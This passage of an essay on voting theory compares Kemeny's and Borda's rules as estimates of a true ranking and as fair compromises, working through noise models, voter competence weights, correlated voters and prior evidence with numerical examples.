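Now suppose that voters order two options correctly with probability 0.6 if they are neighbours in the true ranking, about 0.77 if they are two places apart, and about 0.84 if they are three places apart. In the likelihood, each pairwise vote then has a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0.41, 1.23 or 1.68 depending on the distance. A ranking with *b* first and *d* last puts them three places apart, so the 7 to 2 majority for *b* over *d* gets the highest weight. The votes are then about 1.6 times as probable under *bacd* as under *abcd*, and *bacd*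 is the most likely of all 24 rankings.

If we remove *d*, the most likely ranking of the other three options is *abc*. So *a* and *b* change places when an option at the bottom disappears. This violates local independence, the property that corresponds to the only assumption Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon changed. The rule also fails to put the Condorcet winner first. It is still anonymous and neutral, and it satisfies reinforcement because the voters are still independent.

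The group also loses a practical advantage of Kemeny's rule, which can be used without knowing how competent the group's members are. In this example, *abcd* becomes the most likely ranking again if voters order neighbouring options correctly more than about 70.5 per cent of the time. If the group doesn't know whether its members exceed that level, it can't tell which ranking is the better estimate.

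With a modest change in the noise model, the same method can reverse the result for our thirteen voters. Suppose they order neighbouring options correctly 60 per cent of the time. If they order the top and bottom options correctly more than about 66 per cent of the time, the most likely ranking changes from Kemeny's *abc* to Borda's *bac*. At 70 per cent, and with all six rankings equally likely beforehand, *bac* has a 66 per cent chance of being correct and *abc* has a 25 per cent chance.

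Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon call their assumption more reasonable than a constant *p*, and for most subjects it probably is. It is still crude, because the number of places between two options is a poor measure of the difference in their quality. The best two policies might differ greatly in their effects, while the four below them are nearly identical. On the preference-aggregation reading, however, none of this affects the case for *abc* as a compromise.

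### How much it proves to have a noise model

Young's likelihood argument shows that Kemeny's rule gives the best estimate under a particular noise model. That alone is a weak recommendation, because Conitzer and Sandholm show that every voting rule gives the best estimate under some noise model if votes may depend on one another. For any rule, their proof uses a model in which voters produce only profiles for which the rule selects the correct outcome. The rule is then always right, so it is the maximum-likelihood estimator. This model is implausible because the voters would have to coordinate their mistakes to suit the rule.

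The test is harder to pass if voters must be independent and share the same noise model. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that Borda's rule, plurality and every other rule that gives points for positions still pass, whether the group wants a winner or a ranking. Several well-known rules fail because they violate reinforcement, which no rule based on such a noise model can do. One is Bucklin's rule, which ranks options by how far down the ballots one must go before more than half the voters have included them. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a group of three voters and a group of four both reach the ranking *abcde*, but the seven together reach *bacde*.

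Even so, Pivato warns that a rule can pass the test with an implausible noise model. Elkind and colleagues make a similar point about compromise, noting that one can present almost any voting rule as a search for the nearest consensus if the distance is unrestricted. They regard Kemeny's rule as the best of the four they examined, partly because Condorcet's noise model is so natural. That model is simpler than those for many other rules, but it may still describe voters inaccurately.

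Having both justifications is also less impressive than it sounds, because the exponential link lets us construct a rule with both from any distance that ignores the names of the options. *Voting Rules As Error-Correcting Codes* (Procaccia, Shah and Zick, 2015) discusses one such distance, the Cayley distance. It is the smallest number of exchanges that turns one ranking into another, where any two options can be exchanged, not only neighbours. For the thirteen voters, *abc* has a total distance of 14 under this measure, because seven ballots are two exchanges away. The rankings *bac*, *acb* and *cba* each have a total of 13, because every ballot is one exchange away.

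A rule that minimises this distance therefore declares a three-way tie that leaves out *abc*, the most common ballot, and includes its exact reverse, *cba*. Yet *cba* is tied for the closest ranking by this distance and for the most likely ranking under the matching noise model. Kemeny's rule is more attractive because its distance and noise model are more sensible, and we have to judge that separately from the fact that they lead to the same ranking.

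The agreement also doesn't make either argument stronger. Two witnesses who saw an accident from different corners can corroborate each other because they report on the same event and are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But one of Young's arguments is about which ranking is most probable, and the other is about which is fairest. They agree because both add up pairwise disagreements with equal weights. Someone could object that equal weights are unfair because first place matters more than last, or that they model error badly because voters judge the best options more carefully.

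### Choosing a rule without knowing what the vote is for

Young's argument by cases is valid, but each of its premises depends on assumptions. If the ballots are judgements, Kemeny's rule gives the most likely ranking provided that the voters are independent, equally competent, better than chance and equally reliable on every pair. If the ballots are preferences, it gives the best compromise provided that the five requirements, or Kemeny's distance and the use of the median, capture what is fair. Knowing that the ballots are one or the other isn't enough to justify the rule, because it doesn't establish either set of conditions.

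The compromise argument still holds when the noise model is wrong, but it helps only if the ballots are preferences. If the thirteen voters are judging crime policies and find some pairs easier to compare than others, the best estimate may be *bac* while the best compromise is *abc*. They would then have to choose between an estimate and a compromise, a choice Young hoped they could avoid.

A better reply gives up the claim that Kemeny's rule is best in every case. Committees often can't agree on what their votes mean but still need a procedure. A rule that does reasonably well as both an estimate and a compromise protects them if they are wrong about the purpose of the vote, even if another rule would do better for either purpose alone. This argument needs only approximate versions of Young's premises, and we can defend the premise about estimation without Condorcet's noise model.

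Procaccia, Shah and Zick give such a defence without using probabilities. They assume only that the ballots are fairly accurate on average, meaning that their average distance from the correct ranking is at most *t*. Kemeny's ranking minimises the average distance to the ballots, so its own average distance from them is also at most *t*. By the triangle inequality, Kemeny's ranking is then at most 2*t* from the correct one. With ten options there are 45 pairs, so if the voters get five pairs wrong on average, Kemeny's ranking gets at most ten wrong. This holds even if the voters copy one another or find some pairs much harder than others. They also show that, for an even number of voters and errors that are not too large, no rule can guarantee a better bound for every profile, apart from rounding.

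The guarantee is useful only when the ballots are mostly right. For the thirteen voters it is nearly useless, because even the closest ranking disagrees with the ballots on more than one pair on average, so the bound can't be tighter than two pairs out of three. The protection can also lower the chance of choosing the correct ranking, as it did when *abc* had a 25 per cent chance of being correct and *bac* had 66 per cent. A group with good evidence that its members judge some pairs much better than others would give up a lot of accuracy to avoid an argument about the purpose of its vote. But a group without such evidence has no reason to expect a better estimate from another rule, so Kemeny's rule is a sensible choice for it.

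## Borda's rule and the search for a single best option

In his likelihood argument, Young assumes that the group wants to know the whole true ranking. But a club electing one treasurer only wants to know who the best candidate is. The candidate most likely to be the best isn't always at the top of the most probable ranking, and Borda's rule sometimes finds that candidate when Kemeny's rule doesn't.

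### The most probable ranking and the most probable winner

Young takes from Condorcet another vote with sixty voters and three options, this time without a cycle.

| | over *a* | over *b* | over *c* | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | 23 | 29 | 52 |
| *b* | 37 | – | 29 | 66 |
| *c* | 31 | 31 | – | 62 |

Option *c* beats each rival by 31 to 29, so it is the Condorcet winner, and Kemeny's rule ranks the options *cba*. Borda's rule ranks them *bca*, because *b* does much better against *a* than *c* does.

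Suppose that *p* is 0.55 and that all six rankings were equally likely before the vote. Under Condorcet's noise model, the ballots then give the rankings these probabilities:

| True ranking | Support | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| *cba* | 99 | 44.5% |
| *bca* | 97 | 29.8% |
| *bac* | 95 | 20.0% |
| *cab* | 85 | 2.7% |
| *acb* | 83 | 1.8% |
| *abc* | 81 | 1.2% |

If the group has to name a whole ranking, its best guess is *cba*, the most probable one. But *b*, which that ranking puts second, is more likely than *c* to be the best option. The rankings that put *b* first, *bca* and *bac*, have a combined probability of 49.8 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for *cba* and *cab*, which put *c* first.

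This happens because *c* has to be better than both of its rivals, and the evidence for each comparison is weak. When *p* is 0.55, a majority of 31 to 29 makes it only about 60 per cent likely that *c* is better than *b*, and the same holds for *c* and *a*. The probability that both majorities are right is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. Option *b* probably loses to *c*, but it is about 94 per cent likely to be better than *a*, and 0.4 × 0.94 is about 38 per cent. (These figures still allow the true comparisons to form a cycle. Excluding cycles raises both in the same proportion, to the 47.2 and 49.8 per cent above.)

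To find where the order changes, let *x* stand for *p*/(1 − *p*). A ranking with support *s* has a probability proportional to *x*ˢ, so the total for *c* is *x*⁹⁹ + *x*⁸⁵ and the total for *b* is *x*⁹⁷ + *x*⁹⁵. Dividing both by *x*⁸⁵ shows that *c* is more likely than *b* to be the best only if

1 + *x*¹⁴ > *x*¹⁰ + *x*¹².

When *x* is just above 1, the right side is larger. When *x* is large, *x*¹⁴ exceeds all the other terms combined. The two sides are equal when *x* is about 1.253, which means *p* is about 0.556. When *p* is 0.51, *b* leads *c* by 41 per cent to 36, but when *p* is 0.6, *c* leads *b* by 61 per cent to 39.

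The most probable ranking is *cba* for every *p* above one half, but the most probable winner depends on *p*. A group that wants only a winner must therefore consider how competent its members are. The ballots provide some evidence of their competence. If *cba* is the true ranking, these sixty ballots are most probable when *p* is about 0.54, which slightly favours *b*.

### Why Borda's rule suits weak evidence

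When *p* is close to one half, *x* is close to 1, so we can write it as 1 + *e*, where *e* is very small. Then *x*ˢ is approximately 1 + *se*. To find how likely an option is to be the best, we add these terms for all the rankings that put it first, so the option with the greatest total support across those rankings is the most likely to be the best.

That total depends only on the option's Borda score. Every ranking that puts *b* first agrees with all 66 pairwise votes for *b*. The two such rankings differ only in the order of *a* and *c*, so each of the 60 votes on that pair agrees with exactly one of them. The total for *b* is 2 × 66 + 60 = 192, compared with 2 × 62 + 60 = 184 for *c* and 164 for *a*. With more options, the multiplier and the constant change but are the same for every option, so the highest Borda score always gives the highest total.

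How close *p* must be to one half depends on the number of voters. If six hundred people vote in the same proportions as our sixty, every exponent in the condition is ten times as large, and *b* is the more likely winner only when *p* is below about 0.506.

Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, report a proof that for any fixed number of voters and options, the most probable winner is always a Borda winner when *p* is close enough to one half, and a Kemeny winner when *p* is close enough to 1. They correct Young on the second case, where he had suggested that very competent voters should choose the option whose weakest pairwise result is the strongest. They think his calculations accidentally allowed the true comparisons to form a cycle.

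That can be a reasonable assumption, because people may compare options on several qualities, and the true comparisons may then form cycles instead of a consistent order. The best option is the one that is truly better than each of the others, if there is one. Allowing cycles doesn't change which option is most likely to be the best when there are three options, but it can when there are four or more. In that case, when *p* is near 1, the most probable winner is the option with the smallest total margin of defeat, which need not be Kemeny's winner.

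Elkind and Shah also say that with three options the Borda and Kemeny winners are always the same. The sixty voters and our original thirteen are both counterexamples.

### Choosing a loss function

Kemeny's rule gives the best estimate only under a loss function that treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. A ranking with two neighbours swapped is then as bad as one that is completely reversed. Few groups would accept this loss function if they thought about it.

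Suppose the sixty voters still want a full ranking but care about how many pairs it gets wrong. When *p* is 0.55, there is a 51 per cent chance that *b* is truly better than *c*, because *bac* and *bca* have a combined probability of almost 50 per cent and *abc* adds a little more. The ranking *bca* gets 0.78 pairs wrong on average, against 0.80 for *cba*. So *bca* is the better choice, although *cba* is more likely to be entirely correct.

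A hospital choosing a treatment might care most about avoiding the worst one. In that case *b* is the safer option whenever *p* is above one half. When *p* is 0.6, for example, *c* is the most likely to be the best, but it has a 12 per cent chance of being the worst of the three, compared with 0.3 per cent for *b*.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, in *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, turn this idea into a general method for designing voting rules. The designer specifies a noise model, the decisions the group can make and a loss function, then chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss given the ballots. Statisticians call this a Bayesian estimator. If every wrong ranking has a loss of 1 and no ranking is favoured in advance, the method gives Kemeny's rule. If the loss is instead 1 for choosing an option that isn't the best, it gives the option most likely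 to be best.

They compared this second rule with Kemeny's on the properties that social choice theorists usually want. Monotonicity means that a winner can't lose because some voters move it up their ballots. The majority criterion requires an option to win if more than half the voters put it first, and the Condorcet criterion requires a Condorcet winner to win. The table also includes Borda's rule for comparison.

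| Rule for choosing a winner | Anonymity, neutrality, monotonicity | Majority and Condorcet criteria | Reinforcement for winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny's rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most probable winner | Yes | No | No |
| Borda's rule | Yes | No | Yes |

A rule that picks the option most likely to be best can reject one that most voters put first. Suppose that 51 of 101 voters submit *cba* and the other 50 submit *bac*. Everyone ranks *b* above *a*, so *b* is almost certainly better than *a*. Option *c* beats each rival by one vote, so each of those two results is right with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.6, the chance that *c* is better than both rivals is 0.36, and the chance that *b* is better than both is 0.4. Option *b* is more likely to be best whenever *p*² is less than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is below about 0.618. Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove that, for every *p* above about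 0.586, the rule violates the majority criterion in some votes with more than three options.

A group that only wants the truth has no reason to mind this. But the 51 voters who put *c* first might well object, and they have a good case if the ballots are preferences. The most probable winner is an estimate and not obviously a fair compromise, so a group has to decide what its vote is meant to achieve before using it.

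The rule's failure of reinforcement is more surprising, because independent voters guarantee reinforcement when the group estimates a whole ranking. But in Condorcet's model, the ballots are independent only once we know the whole true ranking. If we know only that *c* is the best, the order of *a* and *b* is still open. One committee's ballots are evidence about that order, so they affect how probable the other committee's ballots are. Two committees can therefore each find *c* the most likely winner, even though *c* is not the sole winner when their ballots are combined. Azari Soufiani and colleagues give an example with four options in which the combined ballots produce a tie between *c* and *b*.

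### A noise model for Borda's rule

In Condorcet's model, Borda's rule is the best way to find a winner only when *p* is close enough to one half, but under a different noise model it is the best at any level of competence. In the version Conitzer and Sandholm use, a ballot's probability doubles with every place the true best option rises. If *b* is the best of three options, a voter puts it first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7, and orders the other two at random.

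An option also earns one more Borda point for each place it rises on a ballot. The probability of all the ballots, if a given option is the best, is therefore proportional to 2 raised to the power of that option's Borda score. For the sixty voters, this gives 2⁶⁶ for *b*, 2⁶² for *c* and 2⁵² for *a*. The votes are sixteen times as probable if *b* is the best as if *c* is. If all three options were equally likely to be the best beforehand, *b* now has a 94 per cent chance of being the best.

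Pivato describes an equivalent model that Young published in 1986. Each voter compares the best option with every rival and is right with probability *p*, but orders each pair of rivals by tossing a fair coin. As in Condorcet's model, we discard judgements that don't form a ranking. When *p* is two thirds, this is the doubling model. A different *p* replaces the 2 with another number greater than 1, without changing which option wins. So a group that accepts this model can use Borda's rule without knowing how competent its members are, the same advantage that Kemeny's rule has for rankings.

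The model is implausible for crime policies, because people who can recognise an excellent policy can presumably also tell a mediocre one from a useless one to some extent. But the model fits some problems better than Condorcet's does. Suppose that exactly one of five suspects committed a crime, and several detectives rank the suspects by how likely each is to be guilty. The four innocent suspects have no true order for the detectives to get right or wrong. Doctors face the same kind of problem when a patient has one of five possible diseases.

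Borda's rule also has a noise model for full rankings. In Conitzer and Sandholm's version for three options, each place the true best option rises on a ballot makes that ballot three times as probable, and each place the true second option rises makes it twice as probable. The model can use any numbers that are higher for better options. With 4 and 2 instead of 3 and 2, a ballot's probability falls exponentially with the sum of the squared differences between each option's place on the ballot and its true place.

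This links estimation and compromise for Borda's rule much as we found for Kemeny's. Borda's ranking minimises the total of these squared differences over all the ballots, because it orders the options by their average place. We can read that total as how far the ballots depart from the truth, or as how far the group departs from what its members want. Squared differences aren't strictly a distance, since going from one ranking to another through a third can give a smaller sum than going directly, but their square roots are.

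### Borda's rule as a fair compromise

Young himself gave the best-known argument for Borda's rule as a compromise. In a 1974 paper, he proved that it is the only choice rule that is neutral, picks the voter's favourite when there is only one voter, declares all the options tied when every pairwise contest is a tie, and satisfies reinforcement, applied to winners instead of rankings.

According to Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Young showed in 1975 that only rules that award points for places on the ballot satisfy reinforcement for winners together with anonymity and neutrality. Plurality is one of these rules, but it violates the requirement about ties. Kemeny's rule, as we saw, violates reinforcement for winners. So reinforcement supports Kemeny's rule when Young's committee wants a ranking, and Borda's rule when it wants a winner.

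Maskin, an economist, defends Borda's rule for full rankings too. He argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a rule from reflecting how strongly people prefer one option to another. In his example, stated here for a hundred voters, 45 rank the options *xzy* and 55 rank them *yxz*. Borda's rule gives *x* 145 points, *y* 110 and *z* 45. If the 45 voters move *z* to the bottom, making their ranking *xyz*, then *y* gets 155 points and overtakes *x*. No voter has changed her mind about whether *x* is better than *y*, so Arrow's condition forbids the change in the result.

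In Maskin's view, the change makes sense because *z*'s position is some evidence of how strong the 45 voters' preferences are. Suppose an outsider knows that a voter gets some amount of satisfaction from each of the three options, but has no idea which option tends to get which amount. If *z* lies between *x* and *y* on her ballot, the gap between *x* and *y* is the whole difference in satisfaction between her top and bottom options, but it is only part of that difference if *z* lies above or below both. So the outsider should expect a stronger preference between *x* and *y* when *z* lies between them.

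Maskin therefore weakens Arrow's condition. In his version, the collective order of two options may depend only on how each voter orders them and how many other options she places between them. Borda's rule satisfies this condition, because those facts determine how many more points she gives one option than the other.

Kemeny's rule doesn't, as our thirteen voters show. Six have the ranking *abc*, five *bca* and two *cab*, and Kemeny's ranking is *abc*. Suppose the five *bca* voters move *b* to the bottom, which makes their ballots *cab*. They still place *c* immediately above *a*. But *c* is now the favourite of seven of the thirteen voters, so Kemeny's ranking becomes *cab*, with *c* ahead of *a*. Under Borda's rule, *a* is five points ahead of *c* both before and after the change.

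Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only continuous ranking rule that accepts every possible profile and satisfies his weakened condition, anonymity, neutrality, a strong form of monotonicity and a very mild version of reinforcement. Continuity means, roughly, that the collective order of two options can't reverse without passing through a tie. According to Maskin, almost all the rules in the literature, including Kemeny's, satisfy the mild version of reinforcement, and the same is true of his other requirements except the weakened condition. The weakened condition therefore separates Borda's rule from its competitors.

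His proof assumes an infinitely large electorate, and with three options it also needs the mild reinforcement requirement. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy all the other main requirements but are far from Borda's. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that there are no such exceptions with four or more options. For any finite number of voters, the only rules that satisfy anonymity, neutrality and Maskin's condition are then Borda's rule, Borda's rule reversed and the rule that always declares a tie. Unanimity excludes the last two. Young and Levenglick's stronger theorem had the same form, with Kemeny's rule in place of Borda's.

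Whether we should accept Maskin's condition is a separate question. He designed it to prevent the spoilers seen in plurality elections, where a new candidate takes first places from a similar one and lets a third candidate win. It does prevent them, because moving a candidate from the bottom of a ballot to the top doesn't change how many options lie between the other two. But a new candidate whom voters place between two others can still reverse their order, as *z* does in Maskin's example. This is how the strategists in Young's six-option vote could make *c* win under Borda's rule.

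The inference about strength of preference also depends on the assumption that the outsider knows nothing about the options. If the owner of a pizzeria adds three nearly identical pizzerias to the list of restaurants, a voter might rank all three between her favourite and the Thai restaurant, but she wouldn't dislike Thai food any more than before. Some people think that a weak preference should count as much as a strong one in a political election, so they would reject the condition even if ballots measured strength perfectly.

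### Two rules with the same double defence

A supporter of Borda's rule can copy Young's argument by cases. Borda's rule gives the best estimate of the best option if the ballots are judgements, and the best compromise if they are preferences, so a group can use it without deciding what its ballots mean. This argument is as valid as the one for Kemeny's rule, but the two rules elect different winners in our sixty-voter example. Having both defences is therefore not a reason to prefer either rule to the other.

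To choose between them, we have to compare their premises. On the truth-tracking reading, the choice depends mainly on whether the group wants a ranking or a winner and what kinds of mistakes its members make. Condorcet's noise model is more natural when all the options differ in quality, and the committee ranking grant proposals has good reason to use Kemeny's rule, while the detectives have good reason to use Borda's. Borda's rule is also the better way to pick a winner when the options all differ in quality but the group's members are barely better than chance.

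On the preference-aggregation reading, the choice between Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule depends largely on which part of Arrow's condition one wants to keep. Local independence leads to Kemeny's rule and prevents weak new options from changing the order of the leading ones. The result can reflect strength of preference if one instead keeps Maskin's condition, which leads to Borda's rule. Kemeny's protection against weak options seems more valuable if interested parties can add options to the ballot, because they could otherwise make preferences look stronger than they are. The case for Borda's rule is much better when the list is fixed and the options are quite different. The issue also arises outside elections. For example, the reward models that developers fit to human comparisons of AI outputs can implicitly apply Borda's rule.

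### When the choice of rule doesn't matter

The disagreement looks less important when the electorate is large and the voters are competent. Young reports the political scientist Bernard Grofman's point that the truly best option will then almost certainly win under both rules. If *p* is 0.6 and 101 people vote independently on three options, the best option wins about 98 per cent of the time under Kemeny's rule and about 97 per cent of the time under Borda's. With a thousand voters, both figures are practically 100 per cent.

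Christian List and Robert Goodin reached a similar conclusion in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). They extended the jury theorem to plurality votes on several options. The extended theorem requires only that each voter be more likely to support the correct option than any other. They also compared plurality with Borda's rule, pairwise majority voting and other procedures. In large electorates, the differences in reliability were so small that a group could reasonably choose its rule on other grounds, such as simplicity.

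Even in small groups, the answer often doesn't depend on *p*. Elkind and Shah simulated votes with five or seven voters and five or seven options, and looked for every option that would be the most probable winner at some level of competence. In more than 80 per cent of the votes, only one option met that condition.

But how large the electorate must be depends on how competent the voters are. When *p* is 0.51, a majority vote on one pair needs more than 10,000 voters to be as reliable as a vote of 101 people when *p* is 0.6. If voters copy one another, even a very large electorate may provide little independent evidence.

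Grofman's point also concerns how often the rules will disagree, so it doesn't help a group in which they already disagree. If *cba* were the true ranking and *p* were 0.6, we would expect about 36 of our sixty voters to put *c* above *b*, but only 31 did. A disagreement between the rules is some evidence that the electorate is too small, or not competent enough, for the choice of rule to be harmless.

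If the true comparisons can form a cycle, more voters may not remove the disagreement. Azari Soufiani and colleagues simulated votes on five options with between 100 and 2,000 voters. They compared Kemeny's rule with a close approximation to the most probable winner in a model that allows cycles. The two chose different options in about 30 per cent of votes when *p* was roughly 0.67 or 0.91, and in about 10 per cent when it was roughly 0.53. Such disagreement can last only when no option is truly better than all the others, because if there is such an option, both rules choose it in the long run.

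On the preference-aggregation reading, we have no reason to expect the two rules to converge as the electorate grows. A larger electorate makes judgements more likely to settle on the truth, but it doesn't make people want the same thing. If sixty million people divide in the same proportions as the sixty voters, Kemeny's rule still elects *c* and Borda's rule still elects *b*, while about thirty million people prefer *c* to *b* and about thirty million prefer *b* to *c*.

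## Voters who differ in competence or copy one another

Kemeny's rule and Borda's rule count every ballot equally. If the ballots are judgements, this can waste information, as one of Young's examples shows. The five members of a central bank's board are voting on whether to raise interest rates. Each votes yes if she thinks inflation will otherwise exceed the bank's target, so the bank knows from experience how often each member is right. A and B have been right 90 per cent of the time, and C, D and E 60 per cent.

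Suppose A and B vote yes and the other three vote no. If yes is the right answer, these votes have probability 0.9² × 0.4³, because A and B are right and the others are wrong. If no is the right answer, they have probability 0.1² × 0.6³. The first probability is 24 times the second, so if both answers were equally likely before the vote, the odds are now 24 to 1 in favour of yes, although most of the board voted no.

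### The best weights

Each yes vote multiplies the odds in favour of yes by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is that voter's competence, and each no vote divides them by it. In logarithms, each vote adds or subtracts log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The best rule gives each voter this weight and chooses the side with the larger total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, proved that no other rule is more likely to be right, provided that the voters err independently, their competences are known and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. For every possible pattern of votes, the rule picks the answer that makes the pattern more probable, so no other rule can do better on any pattern.

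The weight is about 2.20 for A and B and 0.41 for the others, so each strong member's vote should count about 5.4 times as much as a weak member's. Shapley and Grofman calculate that this committee would be right 87.7 per cent of the time with equal votes, which is worse than letting A decide alone (90 per cent), and 92.7 per cent of the time with the best weights. The weighted committee does better than A alone because the weak members decide the outcome when A and B disagree.

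The weights don't have to be exact. Any ratio above 1.5 produces the same decisions on this board, because A and B then outvote the other three when they agree. In other groups, a small change in one member's competence can change which rule is best. If three voters have competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third outweighs the other two together and should decide alone. If the first voter's competence rises to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule.

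In the best estimate, a voter who is right half the time gets no weight, and one who is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, because her yes vote is evidence for no.

Young gives the corresponding rule for rankings, a weighted form of Kemeny's rule, in a footnote. It chooses the ranking *R* that maximises the sum of *wᵢsᵢ*(*R*) over all voters, where *sᵢ*(*R*) is the number of pairs on which voter *i*'s ballot agrees with *R* and *wᵢ* is log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*)). If all the weights are positive, the rule works as if some voters had cast extra copies of their ballots. It therefore still satisfies neutrality, unanimity, reinforcement and local independence, and fails only anonymity, which corresponds to the assumption that voters are equally competent.

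A small difference in competence can change the result for our thirteen voters. Under Kemeny's rule, *abc* has a support of 25 and *bca* has 23. If the five *bca* voters are right about each pair 62 per cent of the time and the other eight are right 60 per cent of the time, the weighted rule chooses *bca*.

### Using experience as a guide

Groups often know how much experience their members have but not how often those members are right. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, derived weights for this situation. In their model, each option has a true quality, and each voter has seen some number of noisy samples of it. The rule uses the number of samples each voter has seen of each option, but not the values of those samples.

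For two options with equally noisy samples, a voter who has seen *c*₁ samples of one and *c*₂ of the other should have a weight proportional to the square root of *c*₁*c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). Four times as much experience of both options therefore doubles a voter's weight. For the same total experience, a voter should have more weight if it is split evenly between the options. Someone who has eaten 25 times at each of two restaurants should have about 3.6 times the weight of someone who has eaten 49 times at one and once at the other.

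For more than two options, they could derive only an approximate rule, which they tested on 100,000 simulated votes over ten options. They measured how far the quality of the chosen option fell short of the best. With 30 voters and very noisy samples, the shortfall was 8 per cent smaller than under Borda's rule, and with 300 voters it was 15 per cent smaller. When they replaced a third of the experience counts with random numbers, the rule still beat Borda's by about 5 per cent with 30 voters.

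These gains are modest, and they come from simulations that match the assumptions behind the weights fairly closely. Pitis and Zhang say their results support giving more weight to diverse sources, but every voter in their model sees different samples, so the tests don't show how to discount voters who share information. They leave that problem to future work.

### Three voters with one source

Now suppose that all five board members are right 60 per cent of the time. Three vote yes, but all three copied their answer from the same newsletter, which is also right 60 per cent of the time. The other two studied the question separately and vote no. The three yes votes count as only one judgement, which favours yes by 1.5 to 1, while the two independent votes favour no by 2.25 to 1. The combined odds are 1.5 to 1 in favour of no, so the majority is probably wrong.

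If five friends are choosing a restaurant, it doesn't matter that three of them read the same review. All three want to eat there and will have to eat the dinner, so they have as good a claim to get their way as any other three. But if three voters relied on the same source to answer a question about interest rates, their votes would provide only one piece of evidence.

Copying can also make a voter more accurate. If the newsletter is right 75 per cent of the time, its forecast favours yes by 3 to 1, which outweighs the two independent votes. In *Jury Theorems*, a chapter in a Routledge handbook, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann see a fundamental tension between voters' independence and their competence. For example, in trials where a convincing liar testifies, the jurors' errors may be independent of one another, but most jurors are probably wrong.

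Most voters neither copy one another exactly nor judge entirely independently. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* shows that, when experts estimate a number, *J* equally accurate experts whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth *J*/(1 + (*J* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Three perfect copies (*r* = 1) are worth one expert. When *r* is 0.3, a hundred experts are worth little more than three, and adding more can never bring the total to four.

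Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing dependent voters into blocs whose errors are independent of other blocs' errors. The group finds the best rule for each bloc, works out how often the bloc is right under that rule, then treats the bloc as one voter with the usual weight.

They also show that the best rule can be strange. In one example, nine voters are divided into three districts of three. In each district, an opponent deceives one randomly chosen voter, who is certain to be wrong, and the other two are each right 90 per cent of the time. Each voter is therefore right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote of all nine is right 88.6 per cent of the time, but taking the majority in each district and then the majority of the three district results is right 90.5 per cent of the time. Reversing every unanimous district vote raises this to 91.4 per cent, because a unanimous district has agreed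 with its deceived member and must be wrong.

The example is artificial, but it shows that equal competence isn't enough to justify anonymity. All nine voters are equally competent, yet the best rule still depends on which ballots came from which district. It also overrules districts because they agree, which would be indefensible if the ballots expressed preferences.

Voters who collude are harder to deal with, because they can choose their ballots to mislead the rule. Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, warn that even one outlying ballot can badly distort a maximum-likelihood estimate. They construct another rule for large electorates in which honest voters' ballots follow Condorcet's noise model. Its ranking stays close to the true one if fewer than 10 per cent of the ballots are corrupt, and the error those ballots cause doesn't grow with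 the number of options. But voters who agree to submit the same ballot may be a political party, and if the vote is about preferences, their agreement is no reason to limit their influence.

### Evidence from before the vote

A group may have evidence about the answer before anyone votes. Suppose a hundred independent voters with a competence of 0.55 split 55 to 45 in favour of a new policy. Each vote in the majority's lead of ten multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.45, so the result favours the policy by about 7.4 to 1. If the odds from earlier studies were 10 to 1 against the policy, the final odds are about 1.3 to 1 against it. It would have taken 56 votes for the final odds to favour the policy.

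The best rule is therefore no longer neutral, because one option needs more votes than the other. Shapley and Grofman point out that prior evidence changes the majority an option needs but not each voter's weight. For rankings, the group adds the logarithm of each ranking's prior probability to that ranking's weighted support. When *p* is 0.6, our thirteen voters' ballots are 2.25 times as probable under *abc* as under *bca*, so a study that favoured *bca* over *abc* by 3 to 1 would reverse the result.

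Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *Are qualified majority rules special?*, calculate the best supermajority rule from the prior bias towards the status quo, the voters' ability and the size of the group. For a club of a hundred members with a competence of 0.55, requiring two thirds to approve any change to its rules is best only if the odds against a change are between about 600 and 900 to 1 before the vote. With a thousand members the odds would have to be astronomical, because the lead in votes needed to outweigh given prior odds stays the same as the club grows, while the lead required by a two-thirds rule increases. A large club that wants to keep the rule needs another reason, such as a belief that a bad change would do much more harm than missing a good one, or that its members' errors are highly correlated.

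The group also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the voters read the earlier studies before they voted, the studies have already influenced the ballots, and adding the studies again as prior evidence gives them too much weight. The voters are also no longer independent, because the same studies may have misled all of them.

### The dispute over unequal votes

The case for weighting votes by reliability is strongest when a group decides on behalf of other people. If the central bank chooses the wrong interest rate, workers and borrowers suffer most of the harm. The board is wrong about 12 per cent of the time with equal votes and about 7 per cent with the best weights. It would be hard to justify the extra mistakes by saying that C, D and E deserve as much influence as A and B.

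Voters in an election have to live under the result, and each has a claim to an equal say that doesn't depend on how well she can predict inflation. A citizen can accept that her neighbour knows more economics and still object if the neighbour gets five votes, because the law will govern them both. Pitis and Zhang, who otherwise favour weighting votes, warn that doing so in national elections raises fairness concerns and may be inappropriate.

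A defender of weighting can reply that bad policies also harm citizens, and that equal votes do little to make up for failing to get a result everyone wanted. This is a good reply when everyone does want the same result. Shapley and Grofman say that their models don't apply where people's preferences differ so much that they can't agree on the criteria for a good choice, though they add that many apparent disagreements about ends are really about consequences. But a voter who ranks crime policies can be expressing a view about both ends and consequences. If an expert gets 5.4 votes because she is good at predicting crime rates, she also gets 5.4 votes on how much punishment is just. It would be better to let experts estimate the effects of the policies, with weighted votes if necessary, and then give every citizen an equal vote on which policy to adopt.

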